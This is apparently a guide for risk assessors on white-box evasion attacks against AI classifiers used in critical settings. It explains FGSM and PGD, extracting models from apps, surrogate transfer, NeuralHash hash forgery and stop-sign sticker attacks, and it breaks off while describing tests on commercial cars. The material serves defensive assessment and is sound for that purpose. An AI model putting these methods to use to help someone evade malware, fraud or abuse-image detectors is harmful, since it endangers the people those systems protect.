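# White-box attacks on AI classifiers in critical uses: the harm they can do and how to assess the risk

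## What a white-box evasion attack is, and which uses of AI are critical

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a set of categories. Mail servers use classifiers to separate spam from legitimate messages, banks use them to detect fraudulent payments, and self-driving cars use them to distinguish pedestrians from shadows. In an evasion attack, someone changes an input to make a deployed classifier misclassify it. The attack is white-box when the attacker knows the model's structure and its parameters (or weights), the numbers produced by training. The attacker can then calculate a change that works instead of searching for one by trial and error.

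The harm an attack can do depends on what the classifier is used for. Misfiling a holiday photograph harms nobody, but missing a pedestrian or a piece of malware can do a great deal of harm. The people responsible for systems like these need a way to judge how likely an attack is and how bad its results would be.

Much of the vocabulary comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It places evasion among the attacks on predictive AI at the deployment stage. The goal of evasion is an "integrity violation", in which the system keeps running but its output serves the attacker. Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) find this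 scheme too complex for practitioners because the same attack can appear under several goals. Their guide from Japan's AI Safety Institute, *Securing AI Systems*, instead lists eleven attacks by technique. Evasion is one of the eleven and means much the same thing in both schemes.

### Evasion, poisoning and ordinary error

The altered input in an evasion attack is called an adversarial example. Vassilev and colleagues define it as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. An assessor should also require that the alteration preserve what matters to the attacker. For example, a malicious file that evades the detector but no longer runs is useless to the attacker. The change does not always have to be invisible, though much of the research on images requires that. Researchers have fooled road-sign classifiers with black and white stickers and face recognition with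 printed spectacle frames, both visible to people nearby.

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion. The attacker inserts or alters training data, or tampers with the model's parameters, so that the model is already flawed when it is deployed. In one kind of poisoning, called a backdoor, the attacker plants a trigger during training and later presents it to the deployed model. Poisoning requires access to the training data, the training process or the supply of models, while evasion only requires a way to present an altered input to the deployed system. An attacker who can read a model's weights but not change them can therefore still attempt evasion.

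Ordinary error also differs from an evasion attack, because nobody chose the input to cause it. Vassilev and colleagues leave ordinary error out of their taxonomy, and an assessor should be careful not to use one as a measure of the other. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes a simple classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, but had an error rate of 99% on altered versions of the same digits. A supplier who quotes only the first figure has told the customer only how the classifier performs when nobody is attacking it.

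Attacks can also be targeted or untargeted. In a targeted attack, the attacker tries to make the classifier choose a specific wrong category, whereas any wrong category will do in an untargeted attack. The two are the same when there are only two categories, but when there are many, the distinction can affect how much harm follows. For example, a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign is more dangerous than one that mistakes it for another kind of stop sign.

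### What the attacker knows and may change

A white-box attacker knows the model fully. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and see outputs, which may be scores or just the final category. A grey-box attacker has partial knowledge, such as the architecture but not the parameters. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical, since they need only the interface that ordinary users have. They say the main reason to study white-box attacks is to test a model against the worst case. But the gap between black-box and white-box attackers is narrower than these definitions suggest. Vassilev and colleagues report that recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also build a surrogate model, a stand-in for the real one, and create adversarial examples on it that may also fool the real model, which is known as transfer.

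NIST defines white-box knowledge in two ways, which could mislead an assessor. The general definition includes the training data, so an attacker who has the model and all its parameters but not the data counts as grey-box. The taxonomy's section on evasion requires only the architecture and parameters. This second definition is the useful one for evasion, because the basic attack calculation does not use the training data. A company whose model file has leaked should therefore plan for a white-box attacker even if its training data are safe.

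An attacker's knowledge of a model is also separate from their ability to control its inputs. A thief with a perfect copy of a bank's fraud-detection model still has to send payments through the bank, whose systems limit what those payments can look like.

The perturbation budget, often written ε (epsilon), is the limit on how much the attacker may change an input. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), Biggio, Corona and colleagues advise choosing a measure of distance that reflects the attacker's effort or cost. A spammer, for example, can swap only so many words before the message loses its point. For images the usual choice is the max norm, which lets every pixel change, but none by more than ε. Some changes are infeasible whatever their size. In PDF malware, Biggio and colleagues note, removing content is not feasible, and adding it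 may shift several features at once. If a test ignores such limits, its results will include attacks that nobody could carry out.

### Why knowing the model helps

Most classifiers first compute a score and then compare it with a threshold. Write g(x) for the score of an input x, and say that a positive score means "malicious" and a negative one "harmless". The attacker starts from a malicious input x₀ and looks for an x that solves the following problem, where d measures the distance between the two inputs:

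minimise g(x), subject to d(x, x₀) ≤ ε

Biggio and colleagues define the attack this way, in slightly different notation. Their attacker seeks the lowest score available, because the owner could catch inputs that score just below zero by shifting the threshold a little.

An attacker who has the model can compute the gradient of the score, written ∇g(x), which lists the rate at which the score rises as each feature rises. To lower the score, the attacker lowers features with large positive rates and raises those with large negative rates. Features with rates near zero are hardly worth changing. For a neural network, the attacker computes the gradient by backpropagation, which is also used in training, so the calculation is fast and any machine-learning toolkit includes it.

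A linear classifier is the simplest example. Its score is g(x) = w·x + b, where w is the list of weights and b is a constant, and its gradient is w. Suppose the classifier has 100 features, each with a weight of +0.1 or −0.1, and gives a malicious input a score of 0.6. The attacker can change each feature by up to 0.1. After reading the weights, the attacker lowers every feature with a positive weight and raises every feature with a negative weight, each by 0.1. Each change lowers the score by 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so all 100 lower it by 1.0, to −0.4, and the classifier labels the input "harmless".

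Someone without the weights might move every feature by the same 0.1 but toss a coin to choose each direction. Each move then raises or lowers the score by 0.01 with equal chance, so most of the moves cancel out. The average shift is zero and the standard deviation is √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. Getting the score below zero requires a shift of more than six standard deviations, which will happen less than once in a billion attempts.

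The informed attacker's advantage grows with the number of features. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that with n features and weights of size m, the informed attacker moves the score by ε × m × n. Random moves have a standard deviation of only ε × m × √n. The ratio between them is √n, which is 10 in the example and would be 100 for an input with 10,000 features. Images are so easy to attack because tiny changes to their many thousands of pixel values add up to a large change in the score.

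The same arithmetic shows how real-world limits help the defender. Suppose that features can only go up, as when an attacker can add content to a file but not remove it, and that half the weights are negative. Then only 50 of the moves lower the score. It falls by 0.5, to 0.1, and the attack fails. To succeed, the attacker would need to raise each of those 50 features by more than 0.12.

Real networks show the same gap between calculated and random changes. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest changes that would make a network misread handwritten digits. For one small network, changes that averaged 0.058 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 made it misread every image. Larger random noise, of 0.1, caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images. In another trial, the classifier still got about half the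 digits right when the noise was so heavy that a person could hardly read them. An assessor who tests a classifier with random noise will therefore learn very little about how well it would resist an attack.

### From spam filters to FGSM and PGD

Vassilev and colleagues date the first adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004, and for some years it seemed possible that nonlinear classifiers would hold up better. According to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a learning-based detector for malicious PDF files in 2013 and tested it against evasion themselves. They later showed that nonlinear detectors of this kind were vulnerable, contrary to what they had supposed. Biggio and Roli conclude that if a system survives an attack that was not aimed at it, we learn nothing about how it would fare against one that was. This lesson still applies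 to any security claim about a classifier.

Also in 2013, Biggio's team and Szegedy's team independently used gradients to produce adversarial examples. Biggio's team attacked support vector machines and small neural networks. Szegedy's team, which coined the term "adversarial examples", attacked deep networks for images, using a method that had to solve a computationally demanding optimisation problem for every image.

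A year later Goodfellow and colleagues cut the work to a single step with the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It uses the loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how wrong a model with parameters θ is about an input x whose correct label is y. A developer trains the model by adjusting θ to make the loss small. The attacker leaves θ alone and adjusts x to make the loss large:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

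The sign function replaces each number in the gradient with +1 or −1 (or 0 if the number is zero), so nearly every feature moves by the full budget in the direction that increases the classifier's loss. For a linear classifier, no attack within the same max-norm budget can do better. The 100-feature example is an instance of this attack.

A neural network's gradient is accurate only near the original input, so an attack that relies on it is using an approximation. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the approximation would work anyway, because designers build networks from nearly linear parts to make them easy to train. Their results support this. When each pixel in images of handwritten digits could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 (ε = 0.25), one neural network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. People can still read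 the altered digits easily, because each pixel in the originals is roughly either ink or blank paper. The high confidence also matters to an assessor, because many organisations send only uncertain cases to a human reviewer, who would never have seen most of these images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the case for many small steps in place of one large one. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, repeats this update:

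xₜ₊₁ = Π[xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y))]

Here xₜ is the input after t steps, α is the step size, and Π is a projection that brings the result back inside the budget. Under the max norm, the projection is clipping, which sets any feature more than ε from its original value back to the limit. A typical run goes as follows.

1. Start at the original input, or at a random point within the budget around it.
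2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every feature by α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Clip any feature that has gone over the limit.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the loss stops rising, then perhaps start again from another random point and keep the most damaging result.

Because the attacker computes a fresh gradient after every step, PGD can follow a curve that FGSM would overshoot, but it isn't guaranteed to find the worst input in the budget. Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from two collections of small images, and they accept that there might be worse points that gradient methods rarely find.

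They also trained networks on adversarial examples, a defence known as adversarial training. On CIFAR10, a standard collection of small colour photographs, their best network had a robust accuracy (accuracy under attack) of 46% against white-box PGD and 64% against weaker black-box attacks. The difference of 18 percentage points shows roughly how much access to the model helped the attacker in that setting.

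Evasion attacks usually take more work outside images. The gradient shows how to change the features, but an attacker who wants to hide malware must then build a file that has those features and still runs. Vassilev and colleagues warn that attacks designed for images do not carry over directly to such domains, because they often produce examples that could not exist. These constraints only slow attackers down, since researchers have built working evasion attacks for Android malware that satisfy them.

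### No proof of security

According to Vassilev and colleagues, the machine-learning algorithms in wide use have no information-theoretic security proofs, meaning proofs that hold however much computing power the attacker has. They contrast this with cryptography, where formal proofs under stated conditions are common. The contrast may be slightly too favourable to cryptography, since much of it assumes an attacker with limited computing power, as Mądry and colleagues mention. Still, most classifiers don't come with a proof of security against even a limited attacker.

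Some methods offer a narrower guarantee. They can certify that no change to a particular input within a stated budget will alter the output. These methods reduce accuracy or take more computing time, and some cover only part of the inputs. Most other defences are in use because they have seemed to work so far, and a new attack may break them. An assessor therefore cannot rely on the supplier's choice of algorithm to set the likelihood of a successful attack to zero. The evidence has to come from tests, preferably with an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence.

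### Mission-critical and business-critical uses

Whether an image classifier is critical depends on its use, since the same model can sort photographs on a phone or detect people in front of a lorry. Official definitions were not written with classifiers in mind. NIST's glossary entry for *mission critical* covers national security systems and systems holding information whose loss, misuse or alteration would have a debilitating impact on an agency's mission, which fits a government database better than a car. *Mission Critical*, a page from the engineers' professional body IEEE, is broader. It covers any system whose failure would directly stop an organisation or operation from achieving its core objective, with consequences that can include loss of life.

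A classifier counts as mission-critical if its failure can injure people or stop an essential function. The pedestrian detector in a self-driving car is an example, because the car may not brake if the detector misses someone in the road.

A system is business-critical if its failure can cause an organisation serious financial, legal or security damage. A bank's payment-fraud classifier is an example. If criminals can get stolen money past it, the bank loses money and may have to answer to customers and regulators, but nobody is physically injured. One NIST definition of criticality, the degree to which an organisation depends on a system for the success of a mission or of a business function, covers both kinds.

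Some systems fall under both headings. A malware detector is business-critical for most firms, but in a hospital an infection that gets past it could shut down the systems that staff need to treat patients. In such cases the assessor should plan for the worse of the two outcomes.

### Risk, and the questions an assessor must answer

The general formula is short:

risk = likelihood × consequence

Vassilev and colleagues describe risk in the same two parts, as the extent to which a possible event threatens a system and the severity of the outcome if it happens. They don't recommend how much risk to tolerate, and they deliberately leave out how an organisation should decide whether to use AI given these attacks, so an assessor has to work these out without their guidance.

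Suppose, with invented figures, that an attack on a fraud classifier has a 2% chance of happening and succeeding in a given year, and would cost £5 million. The expected loss is £100,000 a year. A 0.1% chance of losing £100 million gives the same expected loss, although the larger loss might close the company. It is therefore sensible to consider the probability and the size of the loss separately, as well as their product.

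Likelihood here means the chance that the whole chain of events happens in the real world. The attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that produce the output the attacker wants, measures one step in that chain. An attack that works 99% of the time in a laboratory may still be a small risk if nobody outside the company can get the model, or if a criminal could achieve the same result with a phone call.

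An assessor can work through the questions in the following order. The early ones take little effort to answer, and sometimes the answers are enough to assess the risk without a test.

1. What does the classifier decide, and is that use mission-critical, business-critical or neither?
2. Who could obtain the model or a close copy of it, and who could get an altered input in front of it?
3. If the classifier gives the output that the attacker wants, what happens next, and how much harm follows before a person or another safeguard steps in?
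4. Who would gain from that harm, and do they have an easier way to cause it?
5. How often does an attack succeed in a test with a realistic budget, run by someone who knows the defences?
6. How does the resulting risk compare with the others that the organisation faces?
7. What will the organisation do about it, how much residual risk (the risk that remains after the chosen measures are in place) will be left, and who has the authority to accept that?

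## How attackers come to hold the model they attack

White-box access depends on the attacker as well as the system. A bank's fraud model may be white-box to the data scientist who trained it, grey-box to a former employee who remembers which features it uses, and black-box to a customer. An attacker needs only one copy of the model, so the least protected copy matters most. An assessor should start by listing every copy, including those on training machines, in backups, with suppliers and on customers' devices, and then record who can read each one.

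An attacker can get the model, or something close enough to it, in five ways. The company may ship the model inside a product, or may have built it on public weights. An intruder or insider may steal it. An attacker who can use the system may reconstruct the model from its outputs. Without that access, they may train a surrogate.

### Models inside products and devices

When a company puts a classifier in a phone app, an antivirus program or a car, every customer receives a copy. An attacker can buy or download the product and look for the model in it. This takes some skill in reverse engineering, but the attacker doesn't need to break into the company's systems. The company is unlikely to notice, because the work happens on the attacker's own machine.

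Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured how hard it was to copy models from Android apps. They collected 46,753 apps from US and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) stored their models unencrypted, so anyone who unpacked the app could copy them. The rest used encryption, but an app has to decrypt a model before running it, which leaves a readable copy in memory. The team ran apps of this kind, searched the phone's memory and reported extracting models from 66% of them with unsophisticated techniques. Some of the models recognised faces, read bank cards or detected malware. Many app makers license the same model from a specialist supplier, so one extraction can expose many apps. In this study, 18 of the extracted models were used in 347 apps.

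These counts are more than six years old, so they can't be taken as today's rate. But the weakness behind them remains on any device that decrypts a model into memory the device's owner can read.

A company can check its own product in the same way. Sun and colleagues' tool unpacked each app, looked for files whose names or folders were typical of models, and measured each file's entropy, or how random its contents look. On a scale from 0 to 8, unencrypted model files typically scored between 3.5 and 7.5, and encrypted ones scored almost exactly 8. If a company finds a low-scoring model file in its app, it should assume attackers can read it. A high score only means that attackers would have to search the app's memory for the model, so the company should try that too.

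The Cylance case shows that an attacker may not need the neural network. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2025), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, describe how the company's antivirus product combined a machine-learning detector with a whitelist to prevent false alarms. Researchers worked out the whitelist from the product and inserted strings from it into malicious files, which the product then classified as harmless. Anyone could have done the same, since antivirus companies sell to home users. Vassilev and colleagues list this among demonstrations by researchers that did not lead to attacks in the wild. An assessor should treat any lists, rules and thresholds that help make the decision as part of the model, because an attacker who can read them may not need gradients.

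Attackers could obtain the neural network in Apple's NeuralHash but not the whole detection system. Apple announced the system in 2021 to detect child sexual abuse material on users' devices before they uploaded it to iCloud. The network reduces each image to 128 numbers, a matrix turns these into a 96-bit code called a hash, and the system compares the hash with those of known illegal images. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the network and the matrix from a Mac. Apple supplied the list of illegal hashes only in encrypted form, so the team made a stand-in list from 20,580 photographs of dogs.

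They used gradients both to forge matches and to hide images. To forge a match, they altered ordinary photographs until each had the same hash as one of the dogs, which worked for about 91% of 10,000 images. Someone who knew a hash on the real list could use this method to make harmless pictures that incriminate whoever receives them. To hide an image, they altered it until its hash changed, which worked every time and took about five steps on average. They could also flip more than half of the hash bits for every image with only slight loss of visual quality.

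Hiding an image hardly required the model. Flipping a picture horizontally in an image editor changed 29% of the bits of its hash on average. Access to the model made the alteration much harder to see, but that may not matter to someone who only wants to get past the filter. Forging a match is different, because the attacker has to get all 96 bits right and a simple edit offers no control over them. An assessor should therefore ask what access to the model would add for each of an attacker's possible goals.

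### Models built on public weights

Many developers start with a network whose weights someone else has published. If they use it unchanged, an attacker can get white-box access by downloading the same file. If they fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own data, the attacker knows the architecture and the starting weights but not the final ones, which is grey-box access.

The more a developer changes a public model, the less of the finished model an attacker has. Suppose a company takes a public image network, freezes it, and trains only a new final layer that sorts X-rays into five categories. The attacker has every layer except the last. They can alter one X-ray until the public layers produce nearly the same output for it as for another, and the unknown final layer will then tend to put both in the same category.

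The attacker first has to find out which public model the company used, and often can. Raff and colleagues say that networks trained on ImageNet, a public collection of more than a million labelled photographs, are such common starting points in computer vision that some details are easy to guess. Richards, Nguyen and colleagues say in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap* (2021) that many companies openly discuss the types of model they use, though they rarely share their labelled data. Licence notices and technical documentation can also reveal the model.

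The owner can compare the deployed weights with the public file, layer by layer, and see how many are identical. A more direct check is to create adversarial examples on the public model and submit them to the deployed one to see whether they fool it. A company that buys its classifier may not know where the weights came from, so it should ask the supplier.

### Theft and accidental exposure

An intruder who copies the model file gets the parameters, and may also find the training data, the thresholds and the code that prepares inputs. The intruder has to break in and risk arrest, whereas an insider may already have permission to read all of this. People with this much access may have easier ways to do harm, but a copied model remains useful after the company has shut the intruder out or the insider has left, at least until the company substantially retrains the model.

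Attackers don't always need to steal anything. Clearview AI, a face-recognition company, misconfigured a web service and left its training data and code open to anyone. Raff and colleagues say this created the potential for white-box attacks, but they don't report that anyone carried one out. Having the code and training data is not quite the same as having the trained model, because training involves random choices and running it again will usually produce different weights. The result would still be a very good surrogate, trained on the same data by the same method, and the attacker would mainly have to pay for the computing.

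To check this route, the owner needs to know who has permission to read each copy of the model and who has actually read it. Access logs that show no unauthorized reads are reassuring only if they cover every copy. The owner should also look in test environments and cloud storage that outsiders can reach, since a developer may have put a copy there for convenience. The model files should be under the same controls as source code or customer records.

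### Reconstruction through queries

Someone who can send inputs to a model and see its outputs may be able to work out the model. For example, the linear classifier from the previous section has 101 unknown numbers, the weights of its 100 features and the constant b. Suppose the service accepts any input and returns the exact score. The attacker first sends an input whose features are all zero, and the score is b. They then send one input for each feature, with that feature set to 1 and the others to zero, and subtract b from the score to get the feature's weight. After 101 queries they have the whole model and can attack it as well as someone who stole it.

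Real services are harder to copy because many round their scores or return only the category, and because a neural network can have millions of parameters. So the attacker usually trains an approximate copy, by sending the service many inputs, recording its answers, and training a new model to reproduce them. If the service returns scores, the attacker may not need a copy. Vassilev and colleagues describe attacks that estimate the gradient from the scores alone, in effect by changing the input slightly and measuring how the score changes.

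The Proofpoint case is an example of copying. Proofpoint's email protection product placed metadata about its analysis in the emails it processed. Researchers collected this metadata, trained a copycat model on it, and used the copy to find messages that would evade the real filter. A limit on queries would probably have done little to stop them, because the emails themselves contained the information they needed.

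Raff and colleagues judge that the risk was low because the attack left other parts of Proofpoint's detection system untouched. That is a reasonable point about the harm, but their source is Proofpoint's own response. A customer would want an independent test of whether the altered emails could get past the whole system.

They also doubt that stealing a model through queries is generally worthwhile. Researchers once copied a machine-translation service for a single pair of languages, but such services cover more than 100 languages, and copying every pair would mean repeating the work over 5,000 times. A competitor might as well build its own. This argument is much weaker when the attacker's aim is evasion, because a spammer only needs a copy that agrees with the filter often enough to help plan an attack.

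An owner should list everything that leaves the system, including scores, explanations, error messages and email headers. The owner's testers can then try to train a copy of the model from those outputs, with no more queries than an attacker could make. They should measure how often attacks on the copy also work on the original. Measuring how often the two models give the same output on ordinary inputs is less useful, because they can match on those and still respond differently to an attack.

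### Surrogates and transfer

An attacker with no access to the target model can train a surrogate on other data and rely on attacks that work on the surrogate transferring to the target. This requires data, computing power and some expertise, but no contact with the target before the attack.

Transfer happens because models trained for the same task tend to have similar boundaries between categories. The linear classifier shows how similar they have to be. An attacker who knew all 100 weights could lower the score by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4. Another attacker might have only a surrogate, whose weights have the correct sign for 85 features and the wrong sign for 15. Of this attacker's 100 moves, 85 would lower the real score by 0.01 each and 15 would raise it by the same amount. The score would fall by 0.7, to −0.1, and the attack would still succeed. With 75 correct signs, the score would fall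 by only 0.5, to 0.1, and the attack would fail.

In general, if the surrogate has the right sign for a fraction a of the n features, the real score falls by

ε × m × n × (2a − 1)

where m is the size of each weight, as before. At a = 1 this is the white-box result, and at a = 0.5 the surrogate is no better than tossing coins. In the example, a has to exceed 0.8. If the attacker may change each feature by 0.2 instead of 0.1, anything above 0.65 will do.

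Transfer makes the distinction between white-box and grey-box attacks less clear, because an attacker with a surrogate runs the same calculation as one with the real model and may get nearly the same result. An assessor who writes "grey-box" in a risk register therefore can't assume that the system is safe without measuring how well attacks transfer from surrogates to the real model.

Raff and colleagues oversimplify when they say that grey-box attacks under realistic conditions succeed 33% of the time or less, compared with 100% for white-box attacks. They cite a paper by Richards and colleagues, which Raff also co-wrote. That study trained surrogates and targets with the same architecture on collections of images, and varied how many classes and training images the two had in common. It defined success as the number of percentage points by which the attack lowered the target's accuracy.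 On one collection, success was 35% when the models shared half of their classes and 75% of the data for those classes, which is above the limit that Raff and colleagues give.

Their main finding was that success is hard to predict. On the CIFAR-100 dataset, attacks did better when the surrogate and the target shared more training data (a correlation of 0.81), but on the similar CIFAR-10, more shared data went with less success (−0.43). Results also varied more between runs when the models shared fewer classes. This unpredictability might deter an attacker who gets only one attempt, but it also makes it hard for the owner to work out how exposed the system is. Richards and colleagues offer a partial remedy, a version of PGD that hides random classes from the surrogate at each step so that the attack doesn't rely on any one of them. Its results were steadier, and they recommend using it to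 estimate the least success an attacker could expect.

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) reports newer measurements from nine transfer attacks in an evaluation of 181 image models. Some of the models were defended, meaning that their developers had tried to make them resist adversarial examples. The attacks changed each pixel by at most about 3% of the full range for CIFAR-10 and 1.6% for ImageNet. The table shows the target's error rate, averaged over the nine attacks. The defended surrogate in each case is the one with middling robustness.

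| Target | Surrogate | CIFAR-10: error before → under attack | ImageNet: error before → under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | Undefended | 6.0% → 77.4% | 24.2% → 57.4% |
| Undefended | Defended | 6.0% → 26.8% | 24.2% → 32.4% |
| Defended | Undefended | 12.3% → 14.8% | 28.3% → 30.0% |
| Defended | Defended | 12.3% → 21.3% | 28.3% → 32.6% |

The best attack without white-box access raised the error rate of undefended CIFAR-10 models to 98.4%, so white-box access could add little. Defended models did far better, but earlier tests had overstated their robustness because researchers usually attacked them using undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, the best attack using an undefended surrogate added only 4.6 percentage points to the error rate of defended models, while the best attack using a defended surrogate added 17.2 points.

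These figures also don't cover attacks in which the surrogate differs from the target in both training data and architecture. Fenaux and colleagues trained their surrogates on the same collection of images as their targets, while Richards and colleagues varied the data but kept the architecture the same. An outsider attacking a company's private malware detector would probably have a surrogate that differs in both respects. The owner can test how well such an attack would work by asking a team that has never seen the model to build a surrogate from public data and use it to attack the detector.

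### How much secrecy is worth

Fenaux and colleagues also used their results to test whether a company should keep its defences secret. They modelled the decision as a game in which the defender deploys either a defended or an undefended model, and the attacker chooses which kind of surrogate to use. The attacker's payoff is the error rate the attack causes, which the defender tries to minimise. In the secret version, both sides choose at the same time. In the transparent version, the defender must commit to one type of model, and the attacker learns which before choosing.

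For one attack, an elaboration of FGSM called VNI-FGSM, the error rates on ImageNet were as follows.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A defender who has to reveal the choice will use the defended model. The attacker replies with a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who can keep the choice secret does slightly better by sometimes using the undefended model, so that the attacker can't be sure of matching it. The best probability q of doing this makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

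58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215 and an error rate of 36.07%, so secrecy lowers the defender's error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Transparency raised the error rate in 11 of the 18 combinations of attack and image collection, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the attack, transparency made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the error rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

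Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can be at odds with security. Their results suggest this, but the effect is very small, and to get the benefit the defender in this example would have to run an undefended model about a fifth of the time. The game also covers only revealing whether a model is defended, so it cannot show what a company would lose by revealing the weights. The 18-point gap that Mądry and colleagues found between white-box and black-box attacks on their defended network is a better guide to that loss, although it comes from one network and older attacks.

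The paper also claims that white-box attacks are "unrealistic against most real-world systems" because companies usually guard their parameters closely. It gives this claim as its reason for studying transfer, but its experiments don't test the claim. Raff and colleagues similarly put the likelihood of white-box evasion near zero for an average company. However, their definition of a white-box attacker includes having a copy of the training data, which evasion doesn't require. They also make exceptions for stolen models and models shipped to users.

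Those exceptions are large, because they cover antivirus programs, phone apps and anything like NeuralHash that has to run on the user's own device. Struppek and colleagues expect that attacks on systems like NeuralHash will probably always be possible, since the user always has the model. Models built on public weights add to the exceptions. The claim is believable for a company that trains its own model from scratch and runs it on its own servers, but it doesn't apply to carmakers or antivirus companies, because they hand the model to their customers.

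The table below gives a starting assumption for an outsider. An insider or intruder who can read the model file has white-box access however the model is deployed.

| Type of deployment | Likely access for an outsider | How the owner can check |
|---|---|---|
| Public model, used unchanged | White-box for anyone who identifies the model | Compare the deployed weights with the public file |
| Model inside an app, program or device on general sale | White-box for any customer with reverse-engineering skills | Unpack the product and search its memory while it runs |
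| Model inside specialist equipment with few buyers | White-box for buyers, repairers and anyone who gets hold of a used unit | Take a unit apart, and keep track of where units go |
| Public model, fine-tuned and run on the company's servers | Grey-box, and close to white-box if most layers are unchanged | Count the unchanged layers and test attacks made on the public model |
| Company's own model on its servers, with scores visible to users | Black-box at first, then grey-box as the attacker builds a copy | Train a copy from the visible outputs and test transfer |
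| Company's own model on its servers, with only decisions visible | Black-box, with a less accurate copy or a surrogate | Repeat the copying test using decisions alone |
| Internal model whose outputs no outsider sees | No direct access, so the attacker must rely on a surrogate | Have an outside team build a surrogate and test transfer |

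## From a wrong classification to injury or death

An attacker who has a copy of the model can often get the output they want, but that output causes injury only if a machine or a person acts on it and nothing stops them in time. For example, if two cars miss the same stop sign, one that relies on the classifier to brake may drive into the junction, while one that only displays signs to the driver will leave an icon off its dashboard. An assessor therefore has to trace the effects of each wrong output through the system until they reach a person or something stops them.

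### Tracing an error to harm

For each output that an attacker might want, the assessor should write down five things.

1. The wrong output, including how long the error has to last. "Misreads signs" is too vague to test. "Reports no stop sign from 50 metres away until the car is too close to stop" is precise enough.
2. The action that the system takes on that output. After a missed detection, this is often to carry on as before.
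3. The safeguards that could still prevent the harm, such as a supervisor or a second sensor. If a safeguard relies on the same camera or the same model as the classifier, one altered input may defeat both.
4. The time available, from the moment when a safeguard could first notice the error to the last moment when it could still act.
5. Who gets hurt and how badly, including people who never chose to use the system.

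The assessor should also note whether the evidence for each step comes from a simulation, a laboratory test, a product test or an actual event outside any test. A simulation uses software or edited images in place of part of the real world. A laboratory test uses real objects and cameras but a research system. A product test uses something that customers can buy, usually on a closed site. Success in one of these settings doesn't guarantee success in the next.

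### A stop sign that a car fails to read

For example, a car might read road signs with a camera and stop by itself at stop signs, while a driver sits at the wheel ready to take over. The car approaches a junction at 30 mph, or 13.4 metres per second. Someone has put stickers on the stop sign, so the classifier wrongly outputs "no stop sign" and the car keeps going.

The time available depends on how quickly the car can brake. A car that travels at speed v and slows at a constant rate a needs this distance to stop:

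stopping distance = v² / 2a

Suppose the car normally slows by 3 metres per second every second, and by 7 in an emergency on a dry road. It then needs 30 metres to stop normally and 13 metres in an emergency. The driver has no reason to suspect anything until the car is 30 metres from the junction and fails to slow. The car covers the next 17 metres in 1.3 seconds, and after that even emergency braking is too late to stop it before the junction. A distracted driver will not notice the problem and press the pedal in that time, and an alert one may not either. A driver who brakes five metres too late enters the junction at about 18 mph.

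The car may have two other safeguards. If its maker has recorded the positions of stop signs on an up-to-date map, the car can stop without seeing the sign. Automatic emergency braking detects people and vehicles in the car's path. It may still work because stickers on a sign don't hide them, but a car coming fast from the side might enter the camera's view too late for the brakes to prevent a crash.

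The attack therefore injures someone only if the car's map lacks the sign, the driver reacts too slowly, and emergency braking fails to prevent a collision. The likely victims are pedestrians and the occupants of either car. The danger also depends on where the sign is. The attack could kill a child outside a school on the first morning, but it might go unnoticed for weeks at a quiet rural junction.

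The same wrong output has different results in other kinds of car.

| | Car that only displays signs | Car that stops by itself, with a supervising driver | Driverless car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action on "no stop sign" | Shows no icon | Keeps going | Keeps going |
| Remaining safeguards | The driver, who is already in control | Driver, map, emergency braking | Map, emergency braking |
| Time to recover at 30 mph | The whole approach, or 3.7 seconds from 50 metres away | 1.3 seconds for the driver | No human in the car to react; the car must detect a hazard at least 13 metres ahead |
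| What has to go wrong for a crash | The driver relies on the display and misses the sign | The driver is too slow and the other safeguards fail | Both remaining safeguards fail |

### Tests on commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the first step of this chain on four borrowed or rented cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from brands among the 15 best-selling in the US. They printed stickers designed to hide a stop sign or a 25 mph speed limit sign from the cars' sign recognition, and drove each car towards the signs at 5 mph on the roof of a car park. They had no access to the cars' recognition models, so they designed the stickers using two public object detectors and relied on the attack transferring to the cars.

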